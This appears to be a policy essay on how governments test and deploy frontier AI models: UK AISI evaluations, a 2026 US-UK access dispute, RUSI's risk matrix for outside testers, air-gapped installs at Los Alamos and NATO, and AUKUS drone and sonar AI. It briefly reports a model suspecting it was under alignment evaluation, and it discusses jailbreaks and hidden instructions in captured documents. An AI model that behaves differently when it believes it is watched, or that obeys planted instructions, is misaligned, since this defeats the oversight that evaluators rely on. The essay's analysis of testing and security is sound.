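Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, testing their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, among other fields. Developers take part voluntarily, so a company can refuse or stop. The European Union has gone a little further. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". But the code leaves "sufficient" open to interpretation, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

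The AI Security Institute gets more access than a paying customer would. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

The report's public abstract doesn't say whether the testers used the models over a network or held a copy, how the institute vetted the testers, or when their accounts expired. These details matter even if the weights never left OpenAI, because a stolen login would give an attacker access to a frontier model with no safeguards.

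### What the tests now cover

The AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks with weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain of attack. In its newest range, Zero Energy, the designers did not plant a way in. They built a company network, worked through the likely threats and reviewed its security design, so the model had to find a weakness they had missed.

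GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78%, which would still be alarming, would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

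No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a customer using the public version could break into a well-defended company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

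The institute published these results after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are better evidence of how deep the institute's access goes than of how early it gets that access. Another institute report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use.

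### The dispute of September and October 2026

The US government had been expanding its own testing since the spring. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). At a meeting in August, officials told a handful of companies that the government would not publish the framework for these voluntary reviews, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that were not at the meeting knew little about what they would be joining.

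Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Like Mythos 5, it had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners, which Anthropic described as "a set of U.S. organizations". According to a Financial Times report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the British institute did not get the model for pre-release testing, although similar American bodies did. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

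On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But both governments had tested Fable before its launch in June, so if the policy already existed then, it left Britain time to test before release.

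The request may not explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that it does and dates the request to September. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so either the request came earlier than he suggests or Anthropic had already decided. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners, including foreign ones, so officials evidently had some influence by then.

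On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't oblige them to. Anthropic seems to have resumed sharing, since the institute worked on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November.

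### Testing in turn or in parallel

It is reasonable for the United States to want access first, so that it has some time to fix its own systems before more people can use the model. A model that can break into a hardened network can probably find flaws in government systems too, and each person with access has a login that an attacker could steal. The Zero Energy results came after the dispute, but they make this worry more credible.

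But the request did not fit that aim well. American partners were already using Mythos 5.1 while the British testers waited, and giving a small government team access would add little risk. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving is hardly neutral in this dispute, but if he is right, the larger risk is theft from the developers, which exists whether or not Britain tests the models.

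The British case for testing in parallel with American agencies is largely about time. If Britain had to wait while those agencies took the first 20 of the 30 days allowed for in the June executive order, it would have 10 days left, whereas parallel testing could give both countries the full 30. Britain has its own hospitals, banks and ministries to defend, and early warning of what a model can do may not stay useful for long. In the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations in 2025, models whose weights anyone can download trailed the frontier by six to ten months, and the institute has since found smaller gaps. It doesn't assume that such models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability, but if they do, attackers will be able to use them without a provider that could close their accounts.

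A second laboratory may also notice what the first one missed. Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argues that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI. The US government might not welcome that, because alarming British test results would support the case against letting AI companies regulate themselves. President Trump wants the companies largely to do so, while Narayan planned to say in a speech on 12 October that they cannot be left to.

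Parallel testing seems the better policy as long as the weights stay with the developer. If American agencies find a flaw in their own systems, they can ask Britain to keep testing but delay publishing its results until they have fixed it.

### RUSI's framework for outside testers

The RUSI paper by Hurel and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to match testers' access to the risks that access creates. It covers evaluation companies and independent researchers testing closed models, and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. It was not written for a body like the AI Security Institute, which is neither a regulator nor an independent evaluator. Google, whose models such evaluators test, supported the project. The team consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, partly through three online workshops in late 2025.

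They describe seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft**: someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction**: someone learns enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. The paper's example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing details of its AI data centres.
- **Model manipulation**: someone alters the model itself, perhaps by adding a backdoor, and every later user gets the altered version.
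- **Jailbreak**: someone gets round the safeguards while the model stays unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure**: sensitive material leaks through a mistake.
- **Credential compromise**: an attacker gets hold of a tester's login.
- **Access persistence**: a tester's access outlasts the test, and someone exploits it.

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the real-world harm that any of these can lead to. The paper illustrates each risk with a real case, but few of the cases involve evaluators. Only the LLaMA leak began with a developer giving outside researchers access to a model.

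The paper's summary lists six types of access, its main text lists seven, and its matrix has eight rows. The totals seem to differ depending on whether the paper separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and training data from test results. Each type can also be shallow or deep. A black-box tester sees only the model's answers, a grey-box tester sees some internals or can retrain the model, and a white-box tester sees everything, including the weights.

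A high rating means an attack would be much harder without this access. Medium means the access helps noticeably, and low means it helps only a little. A dash marks a pairing the team considered not applicable.

| Access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Med | Low | – | High | Med | Low | Med | Med |
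| Reading internals | High | Med | – | Med | Med | High | Med | – |
| Changing internals | Med | – | High | High | High | Med | Med | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Med | – | Med | Med | Med |
| Training data | – | High | Med | Low | Med | High | Med | – |
| Test data and results | – | Med | Low | Med | Low | High | Med | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Med | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Med | Low | Med | Low | Med | Med | High | High |

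Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and that seeing answers or test results is the least risky overall. The ratings support the first conclusion but not really the second. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, changing internals scores 18, and answers score 13, which is higher than configuration (9) or tools (5).

Adding up the ratings is crude, and a dash doesn't prove that a pairing is safe. The tools row, which includes login tokens, has a dash under credentials, even though another table in the paper links the two. The paper calls the ratings indicative, and they work better as a list of questions to ask about a proposed test than as a ranking.

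### Two testers compared

A tester who wants to know whether a model will explain how to break into a power company needs only the model's answers. The only risk rated high in her case is jailbreaks, and finding those is part of her job, so the developer should mainly control what happens to her findings. A disclosure agreement and a fixed testing period would provide much of that control.

The risk of theft by the tester is medium because she could distil the model, but a quota makes this difficult. Asking 10,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens, whereas the Chinese firms that US agencies accused of distillation had extracted billions of tokens. A long hacking test would need a larger quota, and the developer would have to monitor the pattern of questions as well as their number.

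A second tester wants to know whether the model detects that it is being tested, even if its output doesn't show it. He needs to read its activations, the numbers it computes while it works. This access carries a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure. The developer would want to screen him first, have him work in a protected environment from which he can't export data, and make him delete the data he collected once he has finished.

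The risk of theft depends on how the second tester reads the model's internals. The matrix puts a researcher who views selected activations through the developer's interface in the same row as one who can open the full weights, but only the researcher with full access could take a copy of the weights. Developers should therefore offer the interface first and give access to the weights only for a test that can't work without them.

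The paper matches most of the risks with safeguards, a selection of which follows.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Protected hardware, no data export | Screening of staff, session logs | Deletion of data |
| Reconstruction | Access limited to the task | Review of question patterns | Ban on collecting data for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated retraining | Time-limited testing | Responsible disclosure |
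| Weaponisation | Access according to clearance | Vetting of testers | Fixed deadline for reporting dangerous abilities |
| Exposure | Tools that block data leaks | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credentials | Hardware security keys | Monitoring for unusual use | Security check before access |
| Persistence | Automatic expiry of logins | Checks when a tester leaves | End date for access |

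The developer is responsible for all the technical measures and shares most of the others with the evaluator. The paper's table of safeguards has no row for model manipulation, even though changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. Isolated retraining covers part of this gap. A developer could cover more of it by running a separate copy for the tester on its own machines and deleting that copy afterwards, so that no customer gets the altered version.

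### What testing between governments would need

The matrix would first need a separate row for models without safeguards. At present, a stolen login to a public chatbot and a stolen login to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that broke into Zero Energy both count as access to answers, with a medium rating for credentials. The second login may be the most dangerous thing a government tester holds, and it should probably be rated high.

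An agreement would also have to bind the developer's government. A contract between Anthropic and the institute could cover vetting, logs and deletion, but it would not have stopped the June order or the September request. Britain would need a commitment from the American government on when the institute may begin testing, how much notice it gets before access ends, and what reason American officials must give. The current arrangement has no such published terms, and the reported reversal could be undone.

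Unlike an evaluation company, a government also has its own uses for a model. British ministers plan to use frontier AI to defend government departments, and intelligence agencies would presumably want a model that finds unknown software flaws. The agreement should specify whether testers may pass their findings to those agencies, and who must be told first about a flaw in American software. Each side would have to accept the other's security clearances. If the institute held the weights itself, the two governments would need to agree on a RAND security level and who inspects the building.

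A contract is also harder to enforce against a state. A developer can sue a small evaluation company that keeps data it promised to delete, but its practical remedy against an allied government is to withhold the next model, which would hurt both sides.

Adding more countries makes these terms harder to settle. On 12 November Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent in Oslo to explore joint AI testing and secure hosting for public-sector computing (Teige 2026, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*). The AI Security Institute had already announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May to share good practice and research findings, and a joint statement with Germany in June. Countries can share their own methods and findings without asking an American company, but Norwegian staff would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. After September, the developer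 would probably want to know that the White House agrees too.

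## AI models installed on sealed government and NATO networks

Hosted access and most outside testing leave the weights with the developer. But a ministry's most secret files sit on air-gapped networks, and a model can work on them only if a copy is installed on the same network. In 2025 OpenAI delivered a model by hand to an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, and Google began selling its Gemini models on a sealed cloud platform, which NATO ordered three months later.

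### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The model would be for researchers there and at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. For the nuclear-security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

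In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). OpenAI had released o3 to the public only the month before, so a model delivered by hand can still be recent.

Accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to a secure network. Keating writes that scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and that Venado moved in August for weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado after a move "earlier this year". In both accounts, a frontier model was running on a classified network by the end of August. The move cut off some unclassified projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers.

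Keeping the model current seems to have been harder than delivering it. The August announcement called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Keating's April 2026 article mentions no newer model on Venado.

Neither account makes clear whether Los Alamos's copy of the model is encrypted. OpenAI can perhaps accept an unencrypted copy there, because the laboratory belongs to the US government and already guards nuclear secrets. It could not rely on American courts or vetting if it sent the same briefcases to a foreign ministry.

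### Google's platform and the NATO contract

Google Distributed Cloud is a set of servers and software that provides Google's cloud services on the customer's premises. One version stays connected to Google, and another is air-gapped. Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The US military has authorised the platform for secret and top-secret work, and Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for it, Computer Weekly reported.

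On 24 November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract to provide a platform to the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. The platform would serve the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) and handle classified work. JATEC is a NATO-Ukrainian body that studies the lessons of Russia's war in Ukraine. It is based in Bydgoszcz, Poland, and has up to 74 staff.

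Google promised NATO "cutting-edge AI capabilities" but did not name Gemini, so the announcement does not establish that NATO bought it. Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) says that the air-gapped product includes Gemini, machine translation and other AI features, though perhaps not everything in the internet version. NATO may have ordered only part of that product. Gemini is probably included, or at least available, because Google had been selling it on the platform for three months and advertised the deal as AI-enabled, but no public document shows that JATEC's staff use it.

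The United States abandoned its rule on AI model weights in May 2025. That rule would have let the NATO agency keep controlled weights in Bydgoszcz, Poland, because the agency has its headquarters in Belgium, which was a favoured partner, even though Poland and Ukraine were not.

The sealed version of Gemini trails the hosted one, and in October 2026 it was a generation behind. Late that month Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on its air-gapped platform (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*). Ordinary cloud customers got Gemini 4 Argon the same month (Morange, *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*). This lag may hardly matter for summarising reports or translating intercepts, but it matters a good deal for finding software flaws, because hacking ability has jumped from one model to the next.

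NATO may be getting its newest AI without installing it on sealed networks. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's help, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise in November 2026. OpenAI probably kept the weights on machines it controls, but this is a guess based on how it deals with the Pentagon.

### From the developer to the sealed room

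A cautious developer would encrypt the weights before they leave its building, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. OpenAI's use of locked briefcases and armed guards suggests that it took the risk of theft in transit seriously, but doesn't prove that it encrypted the disks.

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how customers move Google's own software onto a sealed network. They download the platform on a connected machine, copy it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, carry it to the site and upload it to the hardware there. They then compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the one Google supplies. If a single bit has changed, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

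A checksum doesn't keep a file secret, and it detects tampering only if the reference value arrives by a route the attacker doesn't control. Google allows checksums made with either SHA-256 or MD5. SHA-256 is the safer choice, because researchers have been able to build two different files with the same MD5 value since 2004. To exploit this, an attacker would need to influence how the original file is made, and a state might have that kind of access.

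Portable drives also weaken the air gap. Breaking Defense cites Stuxnet, a sabotage program that attackers allegedly carried into Iranian nuclear sites on thumb drives. Each time someone plugs in an outside drive to update a sealed model, they repeat this risk.

Once a model's weights are on a sealed network, someone has to hold the key that unlocks them. Google relies on confidential computing for this. According to Google Cloud's *How it works*, the connected version of Gemini runs in protected virtual machines on hardware that Google has certified. SiliconANGLE reports that the Gemini product more generally uses encryption during processing and keeps audit logs.

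An unsigned online report, *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, goes further, though it deserves less trust than Google's own pages. It describes a server that loses the model when the power goes off. If the server detects tampering, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back to a supplier. Getting new versions of Gemini requires a brief connection over a private channel, so the server would not count as air-gapped at a strict military site.

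The fast memory beside an accelerator loses its contents when the power is off. If the unencrypted weights exist only there, switching off the machine leaves at most an encrypted file, and restarting the model requires the key again.

| Step | Venado | Google's air-gapped cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption before transport | Inferred | Inferred |
| Transport | Documented: briefcases under armed guard | Documented for the platform software; inferred for Gemini's weights |
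| Custody after arrival | Inferred: the laboratory | Documented for NATO's data, which stays under its agency's control; inferred for the weights |
| Installation | Documented that o3 runs on Venado; who installed it is not public | Documented: customer uploads the software and checks it |
| Control of keys | Not public | Not public for NATO |
| Updates | Inferred: another delivery by hand | Inferred: another drive; one unsigned report of a brief private connection for the single-server version |
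| Deletion | Not public | Same unsigned report: the model is lost at power-off |

Key control is the most important gap in this record because it determines whether the provider can ever take the model back. On a sealed network, the provider has no connection through which to refuse a key, so it has to deliver keys in advance and let them expire. This requires a server clock that the server's owner can't turn back.

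Longer-lasting keys delay a provider's withdrawal of a model but make the recipient less likely to lose the model during an interruption. Suppose keys last 90 days and the recipient fetches a new one only when the old one expires. A provider that decides to withdraw the model at a random moment waits 45 days on average and 90 at most. An 18-day interruption like the one in June 2026 would stop the model only if a key expired during it, which has a probability of 18/90, or 20%. With 30-day keys, the average wait falls to 15 days, but the chance of an outage rises to 60%.

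No lifetime satisfies both sides completely. An allied ministry should at least insist on knowing it, and on holding enough spare keys to outlast a dispute. I would expect most providers to resist the second request. <br>

### What the provider can no longer see

On Google's sealed platform, the customer's documents and its exchanges with the model stay inside the perimeter, as Lagonsin describes for the new search service. An intelligence agency wants this because its questions alone would show an outsider what it is worried about. It also means Google can't tell whether an analyst is summarising field reports or planning something the contract forbids.

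Monitoring can continue, but the customer has to do it. The platform keeps audit logs, and Google has added security software from Elastic that looks for threats inside the site. These tools can catch a rogue employee, but they are little use against misuse ordered by the customer's own leadership.

Even providers with a close relationship to the user face this difficulty. In the Iran war that began in February 2026, American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. After a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). NATO's operational command has also chosen Maven.

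Refusals are the other safeguard, since a model trained to decline certain requests does so even when nobody is monitoring it. The Pentagon appears to see them partly as a nuisance. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause containing this request and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. The documents prove that the Pentagon wanted such a model but don't establish whether it got one.

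Fixes also take longer to reach a sealed copy. If someone finds a way round a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can change the service for everyone within hours. For a sealed copy, the developer has to prepare an update, have it carried in and wait for the customer to test it. On a network where every user has a clearance, jailbreaks by users matter less than hidden instructions in documents. A centre that studies captured files might feed the model a text that an enemy wrote to mislead it, and the copy would stay vulnerable until the next update arrived.

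OpenAI has tried to avoid most of this by keeping control of a model on a classified network. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service in which OpenAI runs and updates the classifier programs that screen requests and answers. Engineers with security clearances help the government, and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

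This arrangement is hosted access inside a sealed network, and as described, it keeps much of the provider's oversight. However, the description comes from a company defending a controversial deal. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to the limits it lists. Copying the arrangement in an allied country would require American engineers with that country's clearances, or local engineers whom the developer trusts with its model. Either could take a small ally years to arrange.

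### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon worries that Anthropic keeps too much control over its model, whereas the concern so far has been that a provider loses control.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to build military prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the Pentagon wanted to widen the agreements in early 2026, Anthropic asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon designated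 Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. This argument has some merit. A developer decides how the next version behaves, and a customer can't tell by inspecting a trillion parameters whether an update has made the model refuse some military task or quietly do worse at it. A commander who relies on a model for planning would reasonably want to know that the developer can't change it during a war.

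Anthropic presents the dispute as one about limits on use, and it promised in February to "challenge any supply chain risk designation in court", Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported. There is also a technical argument against the government's position, which is strongest for a model on a sealed network. A supplier with no connection to the network can't alter or switch off an installed model. It can influence only the updates, which the customer can test first or decline.

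OpenAI's agreement makes the government's position look inconsistent. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures and can update its classifiers while the military is using the model. The government objected to just this kind of influence over a deployed system in Anthropic's case. Tom's Hardware called the conditions the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI "functionally identical". That slightly overstates the similarity, since OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI still has considerable influence over the model. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not carry the designation.

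The courts have split, partly because they were ruling on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about influence. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November (HSF Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

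Anthropic's win in California did not cancel its loss on appeal, because the two rulings concern separate designations. The September ruling matters more for allies, since its reasoning would apply to almost any supplier that updates its own model.

The designation may also have hurt the government. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) have reportedly lost access to Mythos. OpenAI's agreement did not automatically fill such a gap, because it excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. In this case the customer's own government disrupted the supply, and neither encryption nor an air gap removes that risk.

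If an American company's influence over a model is dangerous on an American network, as the Pentagon argues, it is at least as dangerous on an ally's network, such as Poland's, where the supplier also answers to a foreign government.

### Sealed copies compared with hosted access

| Concern | Hosted by the provider | Run by the provider on a classified network | Sealed copy at the recipient's site |
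|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Only the provider's sites to guard | One more site, with the provider's staff present | One more site, guarded by the recipient |
| Distillation by outsiders | Possible through ordinary accounts | Difficult | Difficult |
| Misuse | Provider can watch and intervene | Provider's cleared staff can watch | Only the recipient can watch |
| Withdrawal | At once | Quick, if the provider still has access | When a key expires, or never |
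| Dependence on the supplier | Every day | Every day | For updates, repairs and new keys |

An air gap blocks the remote copying that worries developers most, but it doesn't stop someone on site from copying a model to a disk. Google's platform now lets each virtual machine send up to 32 gigabits a second within the site. At that rate, an insider who could read a 1-terabyte model could copy it to another machine in 250 seconds. Preventing theft therefore depends much more on the people on site and on whether the weights stay encrypted than on the air gap.

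The sealed copy is better protected against distillation. A Chinese company can't buy an account on NATO's classified network through a reseller, and an insider would have to smuggle out a great many answers to have enough to train a model on.

Users of a sealed model still depend on its supplier for updates. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent" on the model. A sealed copy protects such users from a sudden shutdown, but they gradually fall behind if the supplier stops updating it. Google's platform partly addresses this by also running open models, including those of the French company Mistral. These are likely to be weaker than the newest Gemini, but anyone may download their weights, so no American supplier can withhold the keys to them.

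European allies haven't agreed on how much independence they want. Breaking Defense quotes a 2025 report by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, who found "little consensus on what constitutes 'sovereign' cloud" across NATO. Some governments only require the servers to be on their territory, while others want a local company to run them. An ally could meet both conditions and still lose access to the model when a key expires, because neither condition determines who holds the keys.

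## Joint development among allies: AUKUS and the proposed shared frontier project

An ally that helps build an AI model has engineers who can retrain it, while one that borrows a finished model relies on someone else to update it, even if it hosts its own copy. Australia, Britain and the United States have built small military models together since 2023 through AUKUS, a defence partnership best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. AI falls under Pillar II, which covers other advanced technology. Allied governments have not yet built a frontier model together, but the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a way to do it.

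### Exchanging models in the field

In April 2023 the three countries tested AI for spotting military vehicles at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) lists the British Blue Bear Ghost drone, the Australian CT220 drone, and ground vehicles that included a Challenger 2 tank and a hired BMP from the former Eastern Bloc. More than 70 people took part. The teams retrained their models while the drones were in flight so that they could recognise new targets, then exchanged the updated versions. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* (2023) calls the trial the first use of jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous systems for reconnaissance. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) adds that the partners ran the exchanged models on each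 other's drones.

A model of this kind typically takes a video frame, draws boxes around the objects it recognises and labels each one. To make it recognise a new vehicle, engineers collect pictures of the vehicle, mark where it appears, train the model a little further and test it on pictures not used in training. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the partners could collect data, train, test and adapt in under 10 hours in the field, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*.

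In August 2024, the AUKUS partners announced the results of trials at Project Convergence, a US Army exercise. A British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces while a second drone took detailed pictures. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* reports that a human "AI officer" checked the findings and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to make a simulated strike. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says a joint team retrained the AI models and loaded them onto the drones. In another trial, called TORVICE, Australia attacked American and British autonomous vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation, the UK government said.

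The tasks have since become harder. At Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing in Queensland, the Australian Department of Defence says. In March 2026 they took drone swarms to Salisbury Plain for the British Army's annual Warfighting Experiment. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), operators flew up to six drones at once, compared with two in earlier exercises, and improved the AI models by repeatedly confirming or correcting what the models had found in dense woodland.

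None of these accounts gives a detection rate, a count of false alarms or a comparison with unaided soldiers. The ministries have also claimed much the same "first" several times. In 2024, a year after Upavon, Britain said the partners had combined autonomy and AI "for the first time". In June 2026 a British minister dated the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems" to Talisman Sabre 2025. The minister's answer, the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), also describes early versions of an "AUKUS AI Toolbox" that will let partners rapidly train, retrain and share models. The partners had supposedly done all of this in 2023. Engineers may have done it by hand at Upavon, and the toolbox may be meant to make it routine. If so, the partners were still working towards routine exchange three years later.

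### Submarine-hunting aircraft

All three countries fly the P-8, a Boeing patrol aircraft that drops floating listening devices called sonobuoys to find submarines. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the United States had 120 P-8s, Australia 12 and Britain nine. The partners' shared algorithms analyse recordings from all three countries' sonobuoys. A submarine sounds different in different waters, so recordings from more places should make a better model.

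British algorithms first processed data on American patrol aircraft in late 2023, according to Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's laboratory. The partners tested new versions against each other at a US Navy exercise in March 2025. That July, the AI flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The AI assisted the crew, who made the decisions.

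In June 2026, two and a half years after British algorithms had worked on an American aircraft, Britain's own P-8s still did not have them. When asked whether the P-8s had used AI, the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that the RAF planned to fly the algorithms "in the future" and was meanwhile learning from its partners' use of them (UK Ministry of Defence, *Boeing P-8*, 2026).

This delay supports the main complaint in Bryce Barros's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published by the Australian defence think tank ASPI. Barros argues that successful experiments don't by themselves give soldiers anything they can use. He wants the partners to start from a shared military problem and to measure the time from agreeing on a need to first use. The partners continue to hold experiments, including one off Southern California in October 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous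 maritime systems off California*).

### Why small models are easier to exchange

Small models are easier to send over slow links. The partners have not published the size of their models, but a vehicle detector with 50 million weights of two bytes each would take up 100 megabytes. A field radio link carrying 1 megabit a second would send it in about 13 minutes, while a 1-terabyte frontier model would take 93 days.

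The more important difference is what a thief would gain. An enemy who stole the vehicle detector could test camouflage against it until something fooled it. That would be a real loss, but the partners could retrain the detector. Stealing a frontier model would give the enemy a tool for hacking, weapons research and much else, which the enemy would still have after the partners retrained the original.

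Each AUKUS partner also had something the others wanted. Sablon said the coalition was stronger because it was "no longer just training AI and autonomous systems based solely on US operational data" (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Allies would have less to offer in return for frontier models, and they would need consent from an American developer as well as the US government.

Even the small models were not shared freely. In the 2026 experiment, British drones sent their findings to a British server, which passed them to American and Australian servers. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes the search for common machine languages as vital, and says the three countries also had to agree on what a swarm may do before it acts. Soldiers labelled large numbers of battlefield images for shared training, which one drone pilot called "a mammoth task".

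Classification is probably a bigger obstacle for the submarine models than for the drones. A navy's sonar recordings show which foreign submarines it has followed and how well it can hear them, and a model trained on the recordings may reveal some of this. The partners have also not made clear in their public accounts who owns a model that Australia has retrained on British data, or whether Britain could ask for its contribution to be withdrawn. In practice Britain could not withdraw it, because nobody can cleanly remove the influence of one country's recordings from trained weights.

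The Lowy Institute, another Australian think tank, suggests that AUKUS define levels of access to maritime data. A country that can't receive the raw recordings might get the conclusions, a measure of confidence in them and a way to question them. That would be much more useful to a partner that wants warnings about submarines than to one that wants to train its own model.

### The arms-export exemption

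Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US government normally requires a licence to send military goods, software and know-how abroad. In August 2024 the US State Department (2024) created an exemption for trade among the AUKUS countries. According to Sidley (2024), the department first certified to Congress that Australia and Britain had comparable controls, and both countries introduced matching exemptions.

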